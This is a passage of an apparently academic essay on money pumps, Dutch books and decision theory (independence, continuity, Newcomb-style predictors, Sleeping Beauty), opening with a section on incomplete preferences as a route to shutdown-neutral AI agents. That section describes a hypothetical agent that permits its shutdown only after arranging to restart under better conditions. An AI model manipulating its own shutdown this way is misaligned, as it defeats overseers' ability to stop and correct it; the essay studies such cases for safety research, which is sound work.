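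The dispute about completing preferences matters for this proposal because an agent that closed its gaps to do better would start to care when it shuts down. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps can't make AI safer unless designers find a way around their argument. Petersen agrees that keeping several options permissible isn't enough for safe shutdown, and says that Thornley's further requirements are also needed. Another commenter on his article describes an agent that allows its own shutdown after arranging to restart under better conditions. The agent misses a gain if it rejects such a plan because of a gap, but manipulates its own shutdown if it accepts.

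Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents of this type, in work from 2026 that Thorstad describes. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game longer. The training aims at agents that have preferences only between games of the same length, and two scores measure the result:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ most coins the agent could expect at length l)

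Here Pr(L = l) is the probability that the agent's behaviour leads to a game of length l, and each sum runs over the possible lengths. With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent brings about each length half the time. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

Thorstad objects that an agent with a high usefulness score can still incur a large loss. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game 100. A neutral agent that plays both perfectly averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent extends the game and gets 100. Both agents have a usefulness of 1, because the score compares each game only with the best possible game of the same length. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could offer any number of coins. Nobody is exploiting the neutral agent, and its willingness to forgo those coins keeps it from pursuing a longer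 game.

Thorstad doubts that the evidence of resistance to shutdown is strong enough to justify accepting this drawback. He suggests that an agent could prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when someone asks it to. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. This works only if the agent cares enough about the request, and Thornley argues that it is hard to create agents that always do what people want.

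In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a robot's preference for shutting down also depends on whether it is told to. Obeying that instruction has infinitely more weight than the task, which violates the continuity axiom. The robot would abandon any amount of useful work to avoid even the smallest chance of disobeying.

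## Attitudes to risk, and sticking to a plan

Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made choices like these well known in 1979. This pair of preferences violates the independence axiom. A 20% chance of $4,000 is the same as a 25% chance of playing the 80% gamble, so the second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options.

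An agent can dislike risk without violating the axiom. The 80% gamble is worth $3,200 on average, but an agent that maximises expected utility can still turn it down if the fourth thousand dollars matters somewhat less to it than the first three. However, no utilities fit both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the sure $3,000 requires u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000). Preferring the 20% chance of $4,000 requires 0.2 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u($4,000) > u($3,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

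### Swapping a raffle ticket

Suppose a woman with these preferences holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if a wheel stops on green, which it does a quarter of the time. A trader holds a ticket that, if the wheel stops on green, gives its holder a further draw with an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the spin, she pays him a dollar to exchange tickets. If the wheel stops on green, she pays him another dollar to have $3,000 instead of the draw.

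| | She keeps her original ticket | She makes both swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel stops on green | $3,000 | $2,998 |
| Wheel stops elsewhere | $0 | −$1 |

Exchanging tickets doesn't guarantee a loss, because it gives her a 20% chance of ending up $999 better off than with her old ticket. If the wheel doesn't stop on green, she has lost her dollar and has no more choices to make. If it does, her loss becomes certain only when she swaps back and gives up the chance of $4,000.

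A woman who looks ahead can avoid this by refusing to exchange tickets, because she knows that she would swap back and only lose money. Gustafsson has a pump that works on her anyway. She starts with the $4,000 ticket. The trader will offer her $3,000 for it if the wheel stops on green, but she can pay him a dollar now to cancel that offer. If she doesn't pay, she will take the $3,000 when he offers it, so in effect she holds a 25% chance of $3,000. She prefers the 20% chance of $4,000, even at the cost of a dollar, so she pays. Whatever happens in the draws, she then has a dollar less than if she had refused both offers.

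### Allais and Ellsberg

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. It involves four lotteries:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, and lottery 4 to lottery 3. But lotteries 1 and 2 have the same prize in the last column, and so do lotteries 3 and 4. Without that column, the choice between lotteries 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between lotteries 3 and 4.

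The raffle pump doesn't apply directly, because these preferences don't determine what the agent would choose if the last column were missing. Gustafsson uses a coin instead. The agent has a coupon for lottery 3 if the coin lands heads and lottery 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, the trader will offer to replace lottery 3 with lottery 4, or lottery 2 with lottery 1, for $2. She would accept in either case. But before the toss, her overall chances are the same with or without the replacements: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. She foresees paying $2 for no improvement, so she pays $1 at the start to make the trader leave.

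This relies on her preferring to pay less for the same chances. Gustafsson points out that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends Allais's preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

A similar scheme works on people who dislike unknown probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for a correct bet, many people prefer "red" to "black", but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Tossing a coin to choose between "black" and "red or yellow" gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow, and so does tossing a coin to choose between "red" and "black or yellow". The trader can therefore charge people to swap "black" for "red" and "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", even though the two swaps together leave their overall chance of winning unchanged.

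The pumps are less conclusive against milder violations, such as preferring $3,000 to the 80% gamble while being indifferent between the two long shots. To show that someone with these preferences can be exploited, Gustafsson also has to assume completeness and transitivity.

### Risks already run

All these schemes depend on predicting what the agent will do later. To predict that the ticket holder will take the $3,000, one must assume that she ignores the risk she ran when the wheel was spinning. Under this assumption, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, whether an option is rational at a given choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Once the wheel has stopped on green, a losing spin is no longer possible, so she faces the same choice as a newcomer who is offered either $3,000 or the gamble.

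In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Machina (1989) argued that agents who don't maximise expected utility shouldn't choose this way. On his view, a risk someone has already borne still matters when they evaluate what is left. When the wheel stops on green, the ticket holder should ask what she would have wanted before the spin, and keep her ticket. She then has no reason to pay the trader to cancel his offer.

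Machina illustrates the idea with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Suppose Abigail wins the toss. The mother sensibly gives her the treat. If she instead considered only her remaining options, in the same way as before, she would want to toss again after every toss and would never hand over the treat.

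Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. Separability still holds because the mother can compare the outcomes that remain open to her, including their fairness.

The ticket holder could try a similar defence. Perhaps winning nothing after turning down $3,000 would feel worse to her than simply winning nothing. If that regret is reasonable, her preferences don't violate independence, and the dollar she pays to cancel the offer isn't wasted, because it spares her the chance of regret. But this defence doesn't work for someone who would feel no regret and just likes certainty.

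### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different response, resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan even when one would now prefer to abandon it. A resolute ticket holder decides before the spin to refuse the $3,000, and refuses it when the time comes.

According to Rabinowicz, McClennen didn't think making a plan is enough to oblige anyone to follow it. The plan should be a reasonable compromise that benefits both the earlier and the later self. Here, the earlier self saves a dollar. The later self would like the $3,000, but if she were the kind of person who would take it, her earlier self would have paid a dollar to cancel the offer, leaving her with the same ticket and a dollar less.

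Gustafsson examines six accounts of how a resolute person might stick to a plan and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. He thinks she is irrational if she refuses the $3,000 while still preferring it, because her preferences already take into account everything she cares about. The compromise between her selves doesn't change this, because once the wheel has stopped, the alternative to keeping the ticket is $3,000, not the same ticket and a dollar less.

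If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants the $3,000, she is safe, but only because she gave up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. If the plan instead makes her unable to accept the money, like the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast, Gustafsson counts that as an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and it could cost more than the trader charges. If she simply likes keeping to her plans, he asks why she should care about a decision once the reasons for it have gone. A milder rule, to follow a plan unless one prefers not to, can't help her because she prefers the $3,000.

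The objection to paying the trader is that the ticket holder ends up worse off than if she had refused both offers. The best reply is that refusing both is itself a plan. If she can carry it out, she can avoid the loss without changing her preferences, and if she can't, it seems unfair to criticise her for not doing so.

The philosopher Isaac Levi made the second half of this argument about cyclic preferences. As Rabinowicz reports, Levi held that an agent who can predict but not control her later choices never turns down an available option that is better than the one she takes. Levi saw what she pays as a tax on her preferences, and he didn't think that rationality requires people to change their preferences to avoid a tax.

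Gustafsson answers that the pump is an objection to her preferences, not to her decision to pay. Because of those preferences, she can't count on herself to refuse both offers. But they prevent her from carrying out the plan only if she also makes each choice without regard to what she decided before. Much of his case against resolute choice assumes that she should choose this way, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts separability.

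Rabinowicz's position lies between these two. He supposes that the agent could decide on the whole series at once but doesn't. Levi objected that the agent's real mistake is then ignoring an available option. Rabinowicz finds this too demanding, since everyone ignores most of their options. On his view, money pumps, like Dutch books over time, give an agent a reason to satisfy the axioms only if the agent will decide one step at a time.

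### What a commitment requires

An agent that can commit itself to a plan may therefore be safe with the same preferences that cost another agent money, but it needs a good memory. Once the wheel has stopped on green, the ticket holder's choice looks just like a fresh choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, in which she would take the $3,000. She can tell the two situations apart only if she remembers her plan, or at least the risk she ran. A spending record would not be enough, because it would show what she had paid but not what she had planned to do next.

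She must stick to the plan as well as remember it. That means overriding a strict preference, which Thornley's rule about refused options never requires. Rabinowicz notes that a person's self-control may not extend far enough into the future. She could get help, for instance by leaving the ticket with a friend who will refuse all offers. The trader sells the same kind of help for a dollar, so his scheme works only if she has no cheaper way to bind herself.

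She must also know which offers to plan for. If the trader turns up unexpectedly after the spin, she has no plan to follow. She might instead adopt a general rule of always doing what she would have planned at the start if she had known about the offer. But then she has to decide what counts as the start. Before the spin, she would have planned to keep the ticket, but someone who gave it to her after the wheel stopped might have been happy for her to sell it.

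A commitment can also be too strong. If she learns that the second draw is rigged and her ticket is worthless, she should take the $3,000. Her plan has to let her change course when she learns something new, but not merely because she feels like doing something else.

### A penny to avoid any risk

The continuity axiom is harder to defend with a money pump. A person violates it by refusing even the smallest risk of death for a small gain. Bales shows what a trader can do with such preferences. Let A be the best outcome, B the middle one and C the worst. The agent prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Suppose it also prefers A minus a penny to B. By transitivity, it then prefers A minus a penny to every such gamble. If it holds one of these gambles, it will therefore pay a penny to have A for certain, whether the chance of C is 10%, 0.01% or any smaller chance above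 zero.

Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the agent doesn't suffer a sure loss. Usually the penny buys nothing, but sometimes it saves the agent from C. A single payment doesn't reveal anything odd either. An expected-utility maximiser that would pay $10 million to avoid C for certain, and values money in proportion to its amount, will pay a penny to avoid any chance of C above one in a billion. Below that, it will keep the penny, whereas the agent that violates continuity will pay however small the chance is.

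There may be no way to turn this into an ordinary money pump. Gustafsson cites an unpublished paper by Kacper Kowalczyk about an agent that always picks the prospect with the lowest chance of the worst outcome, and breaks ties by comparing the chances of the next worst. Its preferences violate continuity but satisfy the other three axioms, and no money pump can force it into a certain loss.

Gustafsson also relies on the principle that a rational agent won't pay a fixed amount for a prospect that is arbitrarily likely to give it nothing in return. He finds the principle compelling, but perhaps less so than the rule against sure losses. He also admits that an agent might reasonably reject it if one outcome were infinitely better than another.

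Infinite values raise another worry. A stranger might promise the agent an infinitely valuable reward in return for £100. If the agent gives any chance of that reward infinite weight, it seems it should pay, even if the stranger is almost certainly lying. Bales answers that the agent must ask whether this is the best way to use £100 to pursue infinite value, and it probably isn't. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the stranger will deliver, and one in a billion that it would get the reward by spending the £100 on research. It will then fund the research instead of paying the stranger.

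Bales's answer protects the agent against most strangers, but the agent will still spend its £100 on whichever long shot seems best, so a stranger with a more believable story than the alternatives could get the money. Gustafsson considers it fanatical to pay any finite sum for a tiny increase in the chance of an infinite reward, although he accepts that truly infinite differences might justify it. Bales doesn't assume that advanced AI systems would avoid quasi-exploitation. He gives the example of a system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so accepts a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it.

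### Offers without end

Even agents that satisfy all four axioms seem exploitable if the offers never end. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) discuss several such puzzles in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave Eden. Taking any particular piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she seems to have a good reason to take each piece. If she takes them all, she loses Eden. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares such cases to intransitive preferences because the agents are open to a money pump, though it finds no obvious defect in what they prefer.

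*Trust in Bayes* discusses Vann McGee's "air-tight Dutch book", which targets expected-utility maximisers whose utilities have no upper limit. A fair coin tossed until it first lands heads can illustrate the basic idea. The stakes are in units of utility.

| | Loses | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1 if the first heads is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 |
| Bet 2 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 |
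| Bet 3 | 10 if it is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 |

The series continues in the same way. Each bet's winning toss is half as likely as its losing toss, but the prize is more than twice the loss, so every bet is favourable. Yet an agent that accepts them all loses 1 unit overall, whichever toss lands heads. If the coin lands heads on toss 3, for example, the agent wins 9 on bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3. The agent avoids the loss only if the coin never lands heads, which has a probability of zero.

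If the agent accepts only the first three bets, she could win 21, with no later bet to cancel the win. No finite number of these bets forms a Dutch book. The scheme also needs ever larger stakes, so it doesn't work on an agent whose utilities have an upper limit.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) describes their defence as the claim that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. If Eve could bind herself, she could take a million pieces and stop. Meacham argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates, and rejects it. The defence would also help the ticket holder, who loses her dollar only because she can't bind herself to refuse the $3,000.

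Gustafsson instead denies that the expected-utility maximiser has to lose. In the earlier example, a woman can keep accepting larger sums but ends up paying a fee if she never stops. If rationality required her to accept every offer, she would foresee accepting all the later ones and paying the fee, so she would refuse the first. Rationality therefore can't require her to accept every offer. Arntzenius and colleagues claim that she must accept them all if she can neither bind herself nor influence her later choices, but Gustafsson doesn't assume in his proof that she can do either.

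The proof doesn't show when she should stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should leave with what she had at the beginning. If she planned to stop at a million dollars, she would have no reason to stick to that arbitrary figure when she reached it, and would want to continue.

He also considers a plan in which she stops at random, with a small, fixed probability at each offer. She would then be practically certain to stop eventually. But she would have to stick to the plan to leave with her winnings, and when the time came to stop, she might be tempted to try again for more.

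## Losing to a trader who predicts the agent

An agent that satisfies all four axioms must still decide which probabilities to use when its own choice is evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, a woman can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. Her choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so the theory recommends taking both boxes, which gets her $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because it evaluates an act by what the act is evidence for, and taking that box alone is strong evidence that it holds the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia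 of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference as one between causal probabilities and probabilities conditional on the act.

In Newcomb's problem, causalists mostly leave with $1,000 and evidentialists with $1 million. Wolfgang Schwarz, a causalist, doesn't think this counts against taking both boxes, since anyone who takes both gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking one. The causalist also doesn't lose money to anyone. A case in which she hands money to someone when she could have walked away would be harder to explain.

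### Two boxes for a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a case, the Adversarial Offer. A buyer can buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe there is a 75% chance that her prediction is right.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Each box holds money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the chance of holding money is p₀ + p₂ for box 1 and p₀ + p₁ for box 2. The two chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A causalist treats these chances as fixed, because nothing he does today can change yesterday's prediction. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from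 the better box, and he buys it.

But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. His average gain is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidentialist uses this calculation and keeps his dollar. Once the causalist has paid, he can treat his own choice as evidence about what is in the box, so he accepts the same calculation and wants his money back.

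The seller can still expect a profit if she predicts correctly only 55% of the time instead of 75%, for example by putting $2.10 rather than $3 in each box she fills. The buyer still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, while she expects to pay out 0.45 × $2.10, or 94.5 cents, for each dollar she takes. People are often at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

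### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses only on average, and one buyer in four comes out $2 ahead. To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an offer before the sale. Letting the buyer return the box afterwards for a small fee wouldn't work if he knew about the refund, because he would foresee returning the box and wouldn't buy it. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will bring the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to stay away if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He has no way to bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes.

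| What the buyer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Pays on Monday | Loses 20¢ for certain |
| Refuses on Monday, buys a box on Tuesday | Loses $1 (75%) or gains $2 (25%), an average loss of 25¢ |
| Refuses both offers | Loses nothing |

On Monday the causalist expects to buy a box on Tuesday and, like an outsider, expects the purchase to lose him 25 cents on average. He therefore pays the 20 cents to avoid the purchase, much as the coffee drinker pays a trader to stop making offers. The problem is how he will reason on Tuesday, since an evidentialist who knew he would become a causalist overnight would also pay.

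### What the seller has to know

This seller has a forecast of what the buyer will choose and uses it to set the value of the boxes, whereas the classical exploiter may know no more about the world than the agent does. The buyer can't check the seller's forecast, and he may not know his own choice while he is still deliberating.

To keep to the classical rule, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a third party could predict the buyer's choice, fill the boxes and give them to the seller, who never looks inside and so knows as little about the contents as the buyer does. This technically satisfies the rule, but the boxes are a bad purchase only because someone predicted the buyer's choice, so a bookmaker who had only a list of the agent's betting prices could not run the scheme.

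Prediction is easiest when the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code. If she knows what information the program will receive, she can run a copy and see what it does. Bales notes that an adversary's access to an advanced AI system's code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely, which could change how valuable immunity to them is.

### Thinking until one's beliefs settle

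Causalists can object that the buyer stopped thinking too early. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, discusses a man in Damascus who knows that Death will come for him tomorrow in the city named in Death's book. The book is based on reliable predictions, and the man dies if he is in that city. If he thinks the book names Damascus, he should ride to Aleppo. But once he expects to ride to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book names Aleppo, which makes Damascus look better. Armendt holds that a rational choice uses all the relevant beliefs the agent has at the time, including those he forms by noticing which way he is leaning. If the man adjusts his beliefs gradually, they settle where the two cities look equally good, and he then has to break a tie.

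Something similar happens with the boxes. As the buyer leans towards box 1, he becomes more confident that it is empty and starts to lean towards box 2. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz has the causalist remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the box he ends up with has at least an even chance of holding $3, and he gains 50 cents or more on average. He does better than the evidentialist, who buys nothing, and he has no reason to pay on Monday.

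If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, that indecision is no longer stable. The buyer knows that any box he buys will probably be empty, so he would rather buy nothing. But if he became confident of buying nothing, he would conclude that both boxes were full and want one. Schwarz finds it intuitive that the buyer should decline, but can also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. Either way, Schwarz denies that causal decision theory permits the choices that lead to the sure loss. This is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but it leaves the buyer without clear advice when he faces the best predictors.

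### Tossing a coin

A buyer whose choice may be predictable even when he is undecided could toss a coin to pick a box, gaining 50 cents on average if the seller can't predict how it lands. However, a causalist never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the box he thinks is better. He is willing to toss it only if the boxes seem equally good, and an extra cent in box 1 might break the tie.

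Some causalists therefore require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to someone who knows he is going to make it. Buying box 1, buying box 2 and buying nothing all fail this test, and only a 50–50 coin toss between the boxes passes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply by imagining a seller who watches for the coin and empties both boxes if she sees it. Tossing the coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so a causalist doesn't toss it and faces the original problem again. They think such a seller is no less realistic than one who predicts choices. An agent that draws its random numbers in private would still be safe from the many sellers who can't detect that it is randomizing.

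A cautious buyer can also avoid the loss. If he allows for several probability distributions and judges each box by the one least favourable to it, he will buy neither box, though he still takes both in Newcomb's problem. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that a risk-averse causalist can also choose the safe option in a closely related case. But if his risk aversion violates the independence axiom, the trader with the raffle tickets may be able to exploit him.

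### Whether the loss counts against the theory

Causalists respond to Newcomb's problem by complaining that the predictor gives evidentialists better options. This reply is weaker against the Adversarial Offer, because any agent can decline for free.

They can also say that a person sees a decision differently at different times. Before Newcomb's predictor studies her, a causalist would pay to commit herself to taking one box, because the commitment would affect his prediction. If she hasn't committed herself by the time he has studied her, she takes both. Few decision theorists think this change refutes her view, and evidentialists change their minds in similar ways. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, an evidentialist would pay beforehand to commit herself to taking one, but without that commitment she would take both once she had seen the contents. In each case an event explains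 the change: the predictor studies the causalist, or the evidentialist sees what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer just treats a choice differently when the time comes to make it.

On Tuesday he could instead follow the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday, which is a version of resolute choice. This saves the 20 cents. It doesn't help a buyer who first meets the seller on Tuesday, because that buyer has no earlier plan to follow and still buys a box.

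Schwarz finds a 2021 case from Gallow more puzzling. A woman takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the next box and a $100 debt in the one before. Suppose she takes A. If she expects to swap, she thinks that A holds the debt and B holds nothing. If she expects to keep A, she thinks that A holds nothing and B holds $100. Either way, B looks $100 better than A, so a causalist pays $60 to swap. If the predictor never errs, she is certain to end up with an empty box and lose her $60, while an evidentialist keeps her first box and breaks even.

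Gallow's defence is that a person's successive selves are like separate agents, who can each choose rationally and still ruin one another, as herders do when they overgraze a common field. Schwarz objects that herders do this because each wants more for himself, whereas the agent's two selves both want to maximise the same total. He thinks the setup puts causalists at a disadvantage, as Newcomb's problem does, because what the predictor puts in the agent's first box depends on which decision theory she follows.

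### Blackmail for evidentialists

Agents that follow evidential decision theory can also be exploited. In a case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an AI system that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has its source code finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay him. Suppose he asks for $100 million, and sends his demand only if there is a scandal or the system will pay, but not both.

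When an evidential system receives the demand, it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Because it would pay, it gets the demand in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal. A system that refuses gets the demand only when there is a scandal, and loses nothing the rest of the time. The researcher knows more than any classical bookmaker could, because he has found out whether there is a scandal and also predicted how the system will respond.

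### Sleeping Beauty

Another trader can exploit evidentialists without such knowledge. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. Halfers think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

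Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday the bookie sells Beauty a bet for $15 that pays $30 on tails. At each awakening he sells her a bet for $10 that pays $20 on heads. A halfer considers all these bets fair. But she loses $5 however the coin lands, because on heads she gains $10 and loses $15, and on tails she gains $15 and loses $10 twice.

An evidentialist halfer avoids the Dutch book by refusing the second bet. She takes her acceptance as evidence that she also accepts on the other day, so she expects to lose $20 on tails and gain only $10 on heads. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that evidentialist halfers and causalist thirders are both safe from Dutch books in problems like this one. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, a 2026 defence of the halfers, therefore argues that causal decision theory does not suit the problem.

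Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops that assumption. In his version, Beauty always wakes on both days. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bookie sells Beauty bet 1 beforehand and offers her bet 2 whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

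| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: costs $20, pays $42 if grey | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bet 2: costs $24, pays $33 if opposite | −$24 | +$9 on each day |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Bet 1 is favourable on any view because it pays $21 on average. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that there are now three equally likely possibilities, and that the other day's room is black in two of them. A causalist values bet 2 at 2/3 × $33 = $22 and refuses to pay $24. An evidentialist takes her acceptance as evidence that she would also accept in a black room. She expects 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept in a black room.

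Conitzer thinks her mistake is counting what she would win in a black room but not what she would lose there. The black-room bet loses when Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, and waking in a white room rules out that case. The bookie doesn't have to predict her or know what day it is. He could sleep and forget along with her, and even tell her the scheme in advance.

An evidentialist could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable unless she has reason to think the colour affects her. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, for example, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well. The evidentialist could also use evidential reasoning only for facts about the environment, such as a predictor's forecast, and not for her own other choices. Conitzer allows that this may be possible, though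 he isn't sure the restricted theory would be coherent. Beauty could also decide on Sunday. Always accepting bet 2 loses $24 half the time and gains $18 half the time, an average loss of $3, so she would plan to refuse it. But she would then have to keep to that plan when accepting looked $4 better.

The sure loss doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who reason alike, share a bank account and can't communicate. One wakes whenever Beauty would have been in the white room, and the other whenever she would have been in the black room. If both are evidentialists, each assumes that the other will do as she does, and their account loses $2 however the coins land. Conitzer concedes that a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one person. The two people could avoid the loss by agreeing beforehand to refuse bet 2.

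## Exploitability and harmful loss

Conitzer's two evidentialists lose $2 from their joint account however the coins land, but only if a bookie finds them, offers the bets and collects. Philosophers can take the bookie for granted, because they want to know what a possible loss shows about an agent's rationality. Someone who owns a trading program and wonders whether to repair it has to ask what will actually happen. To get from "this agent is exploitable" to "it will lose something that matters, so I should change it", she needs five premises:

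1. The agent would accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
2. Somebody will offer it those trades, or events will.
3. It will accept enough of them to lose a significant amount before anyone stops it.
4. Nothing it gains elsewhere will make up for the loss.
5. Preventing the loss costs less than the loss itself.

Dutch books and money pumps show only that the agent would accept the trades. Whether this matters depends on the agent's surroundings, what its owner wants and what repairs would require. The owner should worry about harmful losses, which are losses that actually occur and leave the relevant party worse off, by that party's own standard, than a realistic alternative would have.

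### Exploitable agents that nobody exploits

Suppose a company board of Alice, Bob and Carol has to choose a city for a new office. Alice ranks Hull first, then Leeds, then York. Bob ranks Leeds first, then York, then Hull. Carol ranks York first, then Hull, then Leeds. Each ranking is consistent, but the board prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull and Hull to Leeds, each by two votes to one. An estate agent who knew this could try charging the board a fee for every switch.

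Bales uses boards with preferences of this kind as evidence that exploitability may do little harm. Ruthless competition between companies should eliminate expensive ways of making decisions, yet many boards decide by majority vote. He infers that either the cycles cause no serious harm or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. He makes a similar point about democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the next Z to X.

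Bales himself calls these arguments "handwavey". A cycle can also harm a company without the company paying a fee. If a majority of the board prefers York to Hull, Leeds to York, and Hull to Leeds, a chair who wants Leeds can get it by holding the vote between York and Hull first and then putting York, the winner, against Leeds.

An exploiter can profit from an agent's cyclic preferences only if it knows them, wants to take advantage of them and can make the trades. Bales gives the example of an AI system whose preferences about a rare mineral can be exploited only by someone who can get the mineral. In Rabinowicz's pump for agents with foresight, the trader must also be persistent enough to return after a refusal. Dutch books have the same practical limits. Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) accepts the critics' point that no clever bookie both knows his degrees of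 belief and can force him to bet.

An agent can lose money without anyone exploiting it. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes someone who will pay $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 for one from there to San Jose, and $50 for one back to Berkeley. She spends $150 and ends up where she started, even if the drivers know nothing about her preferences.

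Bales accepts that events can lead an agent round a cycle like this, but he thinks this justifies immunity only to the patterns that are likely to come up naturally. An adversary, by contrast, could target any exploitable preference. A traveller who finds herself back in Berkeley with $150 less will probably hesitate before setting off again, but a program that keeps no record of its earlier trips might go straight round again.

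### Losses that another account repays

In another of Bales's examples, someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. She ends up with an apple again and is three pennies poorer, but this may not be a harmful loss. She might be a painter who wanted to paint a banana at noon, a carrot at two o'clock and an apple at four, in which case the trades gave her what she wanted.

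An observer can always invent a story of this kind, so the trades alone don't show whether she lost anything. This is easier to check when an agent trades for a principal, because one can ask the principal whether having a banana for two hours was worth a penny.

The philosopher Patrick Maher gives an example with a much larger repayment. A superior being offers a man eternal bliss if he comes to believe that pigs can fly, which he could do by taking a drug. If the man accepts, a bookie could pay him one cent for a bet that pays $1 if pigs can fly, then sell it back to him for 99 cents once the drug has worked. The man would lose 98 cents, whether or not pigs can fly, and gain eternal bliss.

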